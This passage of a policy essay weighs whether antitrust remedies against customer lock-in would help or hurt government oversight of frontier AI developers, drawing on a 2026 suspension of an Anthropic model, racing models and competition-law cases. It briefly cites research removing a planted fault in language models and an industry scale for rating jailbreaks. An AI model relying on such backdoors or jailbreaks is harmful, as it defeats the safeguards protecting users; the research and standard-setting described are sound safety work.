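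*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to help outside researchers without adding frontier developers. Within three months of releasing a frontier model, a company would have to publish a small model trained on the same data, with 0.5% to 5% as many weights. The paper estimates that a version with 8 billion weights would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1% of a frontier training budget. Its best evidence is that safety fixes carry over between model sizes. One adjustment learned on a model with half a billion weights reduced how often a planted fault appeared in a model with 3 billion weights, from nearly 100% of trials to under 5%.

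That is a sixfold difference in size, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times larger than its public version. The proposal would help researchers study how models work, but a small model might not show the dangerous abilities that make the large one worth inspecting. Khawam (2026) also points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a company loses control of weights once it publishes them.

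2. A dominant developer can shape the rules.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, worry about lobbying by dominant AI companies because so much money is at stake in a technology that might touch the whole economy. But companies don't need to be dominant to lobby. OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms and many startups all opposed the 2024 California bill that would have required outside audits, so having more companies in the industry added to the opposition to that bill.

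Competition can make supervision easier when companies disagree. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million that favours light regulation. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group campaigning for stronger rules. Legislators therefore hear two expert accounts of what a rule would cost, instead of one company's account. Microsoft's competitors similarly informed the Justice Department in the 1990s.

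3. A dominant developer can become too important to restrain.

The speed of the June order suggests that no AI developer had reached this point, but the order was an easy case. The models were three days old, and Forrester noted that most large companies had yet to build much on them. Anthropic's older models stayed available. Turning off every version of Claude would have been a far more serious decision. Rozenshtein thought that even the narrower ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry if it had lasted.

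Customers who cannot switch also side with their supplier in any dispute with a regulator, because a penalty that stops the service hurts them too. During the shutdown, the research firm Gartner advised its clients to work out which tasks they could move to approved alternatives, including OpenAI's and Google's models. Clients who could move quickly had less reason to demand that the government back down. This is the best reason to expect lock-in remedies to improve oversight, and it holds even if customers don't care about safety, as long as they can leave when a government acts.

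4. Lock-in remedies reduce this power, because customers can leave an unsafe supplier.

Customers who switch suppliers may well leave the careful ones. Gizmodo reported that hours after Fable 5 came out, early users were complaining that its sensitive safeguards made it close to unusable, and that many businesses preferred cheaper models. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company admits that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. A rival could use immediate deletion of all data as a selling point.

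People sometimes choose an AI product on principle. In early 2026, Claude topped Apple's American download chart days after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. But those users were reacting to a very public dispute. Few customers can judge how well a developer tests for dangerous abilities, and many of the people at risk are not customers.

### The argument that competition hurts

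The opposing argument has three premises, which together imply that lock-in remedies would make oversight worse.

1. Remedies add developers or quicken the race.

Lock-in remedies would probably add few frontier developers, because switching costs are a small part of what keeps newcomers out. Training a leading model requires scarce chips, data centres and specialists, and a newcomer has to pay for them before it can compete for customers. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a remedy that gave an entrant a fifth more money to spend would cover less than three months of cost growth. Entry did not rise after the Microsoft settlement either, even though a new infrastructure program cost far less than a frontier model.

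The orders on Android and search data will mostly help companies that build assistants and search tools on models others have trained. A rule that forced developers to serve everyone equally could go further and help create near-frontier rivals cheaply, unless it let developers refuse access for distillation. In distillation, a company with generous access to a model sends it huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this with Claude.

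Remedies are more likely to speed up the race among existing developers. If customers can switch in an afternoon, each new release wins or loses business immediately, which rewards releasing a month earlier. Vipra and Korinek add that concentration could also speed up development, because a few companies earning monopoly profits would have more to spend on the next model.

2. Racing firms spend less on safety.

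*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

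The other quantities describe the race:

- n is the number of teams.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- µ is the range of capability. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race and skimping on safety gains little.

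Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ. Winning gives it s, and losing to an equally careful rival gives it s × (1 − e), so the difference is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster likelier whenever this team wins, which is one time in n, so it costs ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

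s = µ ÷ (e × n), or 1 if that is larger than 1

With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose a safety level of s = 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. Each team in a crowded race will probably lose, so the risk it would create by winning deters it less.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster, again with e = 0.5:

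| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The percentages depend on arbitrary inputs, but the pattern is informative. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom comes first out of five. The danger also rises when teams know each other's progress, since a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. This favours showing a developer's progress to inspectors in confidence over publishing it where competitors can read it.

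Lock-in remedies can also lower enmity (e), a point often missing from the argument against them. Being first is worth most when customers can never leave afterwards. If easy switching made second place tolerable, and e fell from 0.5 to 0.2, five teams that knew nothing about capabilities would be as safe as two teams with e at 0.5 (0.2 × 5 = 0.5 × 2). Nobody knows whether a real remedy would have an effect that large, and it would surely do little about enmity between the United States and China.

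Later researchers questioned whether races always work this way. *To Regulate or Not* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2020) models developers who choose between safe and risky conduct at each stage. In this model, reckless developers win when the race is short, but in a long race some risk-taking can leave society better off, so punishing all of it could do harm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) accepts that competition can lead companies to underinvest in safety, but treats this as a problem of trust that companies can partly solve by making promises others can check. Companies also face lawsuits, regulators and angry customers, none of which appear in the 2013 model.

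Anthropic's conduct before June does not fit well with the premise that competition leads developers to neglect safeguards. By its own account, the company moved staff from other teams in the month before Fable's launch and doubled the number of people working on safeguards, even though OpenAI and Google were close behind. But officials had been watching since April, when Anthropic announced that an earlier Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and the race might have gone differently without supervision.

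3. Supervisors must watch more firms.

If remedies mostly add companies that build on existing models, supervisors' work grows more slowly than the number of firms, because the new companies' requests still pass through the servers of a few frontier developers. This doesn't apply to companies that run open-weight models themselves.

The June order shows that a government can command a few firms quickly. A single letter shut down two models worldwide, and OpenAI then changed its launch after a request. But Anthropic had reportedly refused a request before the letter, so the legal threat seems to have mattered at least as much as the small number of companies. Anthropic also had unusual reasons to resolve the dispute afterwards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, mentions its federal contracts and its plans to sell shares to the public.

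Officials controlled the company without supervising it very well. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision rested on no formal testing or agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same flaws, the order removed two products but left the ability available in others, including a Chinese model that the Commerce Department could not withdraw by writing to an American company. Competition made supervision easier here because Anthropic's claim could be checked against comparable models from other companies, which would have been impossible with a single developer. Researchers at Amazon, a separate company, also found the original fault, which no government test had identified.

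Public oversight did badly throughout. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about who may use these models moving quietly out of open politics. Conner's earlier article describes a hypothetical president who secretly approves the release of one company's model and blocks a competitor's, or gives one political party early access. Having few developers would make such arrangements easier to keep secret. A law with published standards and a right to go to court would guard against them. Anthropic and its critics in Washington have both said they want a legal process for blocking dangerous models.

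### Regulating the leaders like utilities

Vipra and Korinek want to avoid choosing between one developer and many. They propose that antitrust authorities keep the market open to challengers, and that regulators supervise whoever leads it roughly as they supervise electricity companies.

Vipra and Korinek started from costs. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $20 a year to run for each customer. If the developer recovers the training cost in one year, the yearly cost per customer is $120 with 10 million customers and $30 with 100 million. The larger company can undercut the smaller one, so the market tends towards a natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than two. They expected this tendency at the frontier and strong competition among weaker models, though they thought the market might be large enough for more than one leader.

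They list several possible duties for a leading developer. It might need a licence, which it could lose if its model caused certain harms. It might also have to disclose its test results, accept safety audits and serve similar customers on equal terms, a duty that the AI Neutrality proposal later developed. They also borrow from banking rules, which require large banks to hold capital in proportion to their risks. A large developer could likewise have to spend on safety research in proportion to its own risks.

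The forecast of monopoly looks weaker now than it did in 2023, with four companies almost level on the Arena leaderboard. A regulator could still apply the safety duties to every developer above some level of capability, whether there are two or ten. Only the duties on prices depend on monopoly, and Vipra and Korinek concede that these would be hard to set, because the regulator cannot easily see a company's costs and those costs change quickly.

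AT&T was a regulated telephone utility for most of the twentieth century, and its regulator often protected it. In the 1950s the company forbade customers to attach the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece for privacy, saying it harmed the telephone service. The Federal Communications Commission agreed, but a court overruled it in 1956. An AI regulator that dealt with the same few companies every week could likewise come to accept their safety arguments against competitors.

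Compliance costs can have the same effect even when sympathy plays no part. If audits and reports cost $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $100 million. Setting the threshold by capability would spare most small firms, but not one trying to join the leaders.

A utility's duty to keep its service running would also conflict with safety. Vipra and Korinek want developers to notify customers of outages and keep them to a minimum, since some businesses cannot easily switch. In June, however, the government wanted service interrupted. A workable law would need an emergency power to suspend a model and a deadline by which the regulator must either publish its reasons or allow the model back into service.

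### Agreements between rivals

Armstrong and colleagues recommend that racing teams share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from doing these things. A merger of two leading developers would reduce the number of racing teams, but antitrust authorities would very probably try to block it.

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, saying that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that a court may not excuse an agreement merely because competition itself might be harmful. If four AI developers agreed to hold back every new model for three months of testing, customers would wait longer for better products, and the developers' best justification would closely resemble the engineers' safety argument.

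Courts have some reason to be suspicious when competitors cooperate for a public benefit, because the companies can use the cooperation to delay it. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused the American car makers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing over them. The companies settled that year. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement.

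Most of the safety work that AI developers now do together is much less exposed to antitrust challenge. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. As long as each company decides for itself what to release, sharing such a scale resembles ordinary standard-setting, which American law treats fairly leniently. In 2014 the American competition agencies said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law.

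Antitrust law probably deters the strongest safety commitments but not weaker ones. There is little direct evidence that companies have abandoned safety agreements on their lawyers' advice, though such advice would seldom become public. Legal uncertainty may have grown since December 2024, when the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them.

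Competitors may lawfully lobby together for a rule that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves. If the law requires three months of testing, developers don't have to promise each other anything. That is cleaner than an exemption from antitrust law, but it brings back the worry about companies writing their own rules. If legislators do grant an exemption, the car makers' cases suggest that it could let developers agree to meet a minimum safety standard, provided a regulator reviews the agreement first, but should never let them agree not to exceed one.
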